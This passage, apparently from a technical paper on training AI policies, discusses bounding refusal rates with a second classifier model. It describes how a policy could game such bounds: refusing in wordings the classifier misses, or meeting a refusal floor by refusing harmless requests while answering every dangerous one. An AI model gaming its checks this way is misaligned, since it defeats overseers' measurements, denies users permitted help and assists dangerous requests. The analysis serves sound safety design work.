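This bound would cover every wording that the second model recognises as a refusal, but it would depend on the accuracy of that model's labels. If the second model misses 5% of refusals, the policy can exceed a ceiling by learning to refuse in the wordings that the second model misses. The designer would also have to specify which prompts the bound covers. A policy can meet a 20% floor on the average refusal rate over all prompts by refusing harmless requests that make up one fifth of the data, while answering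 every dangerous one.
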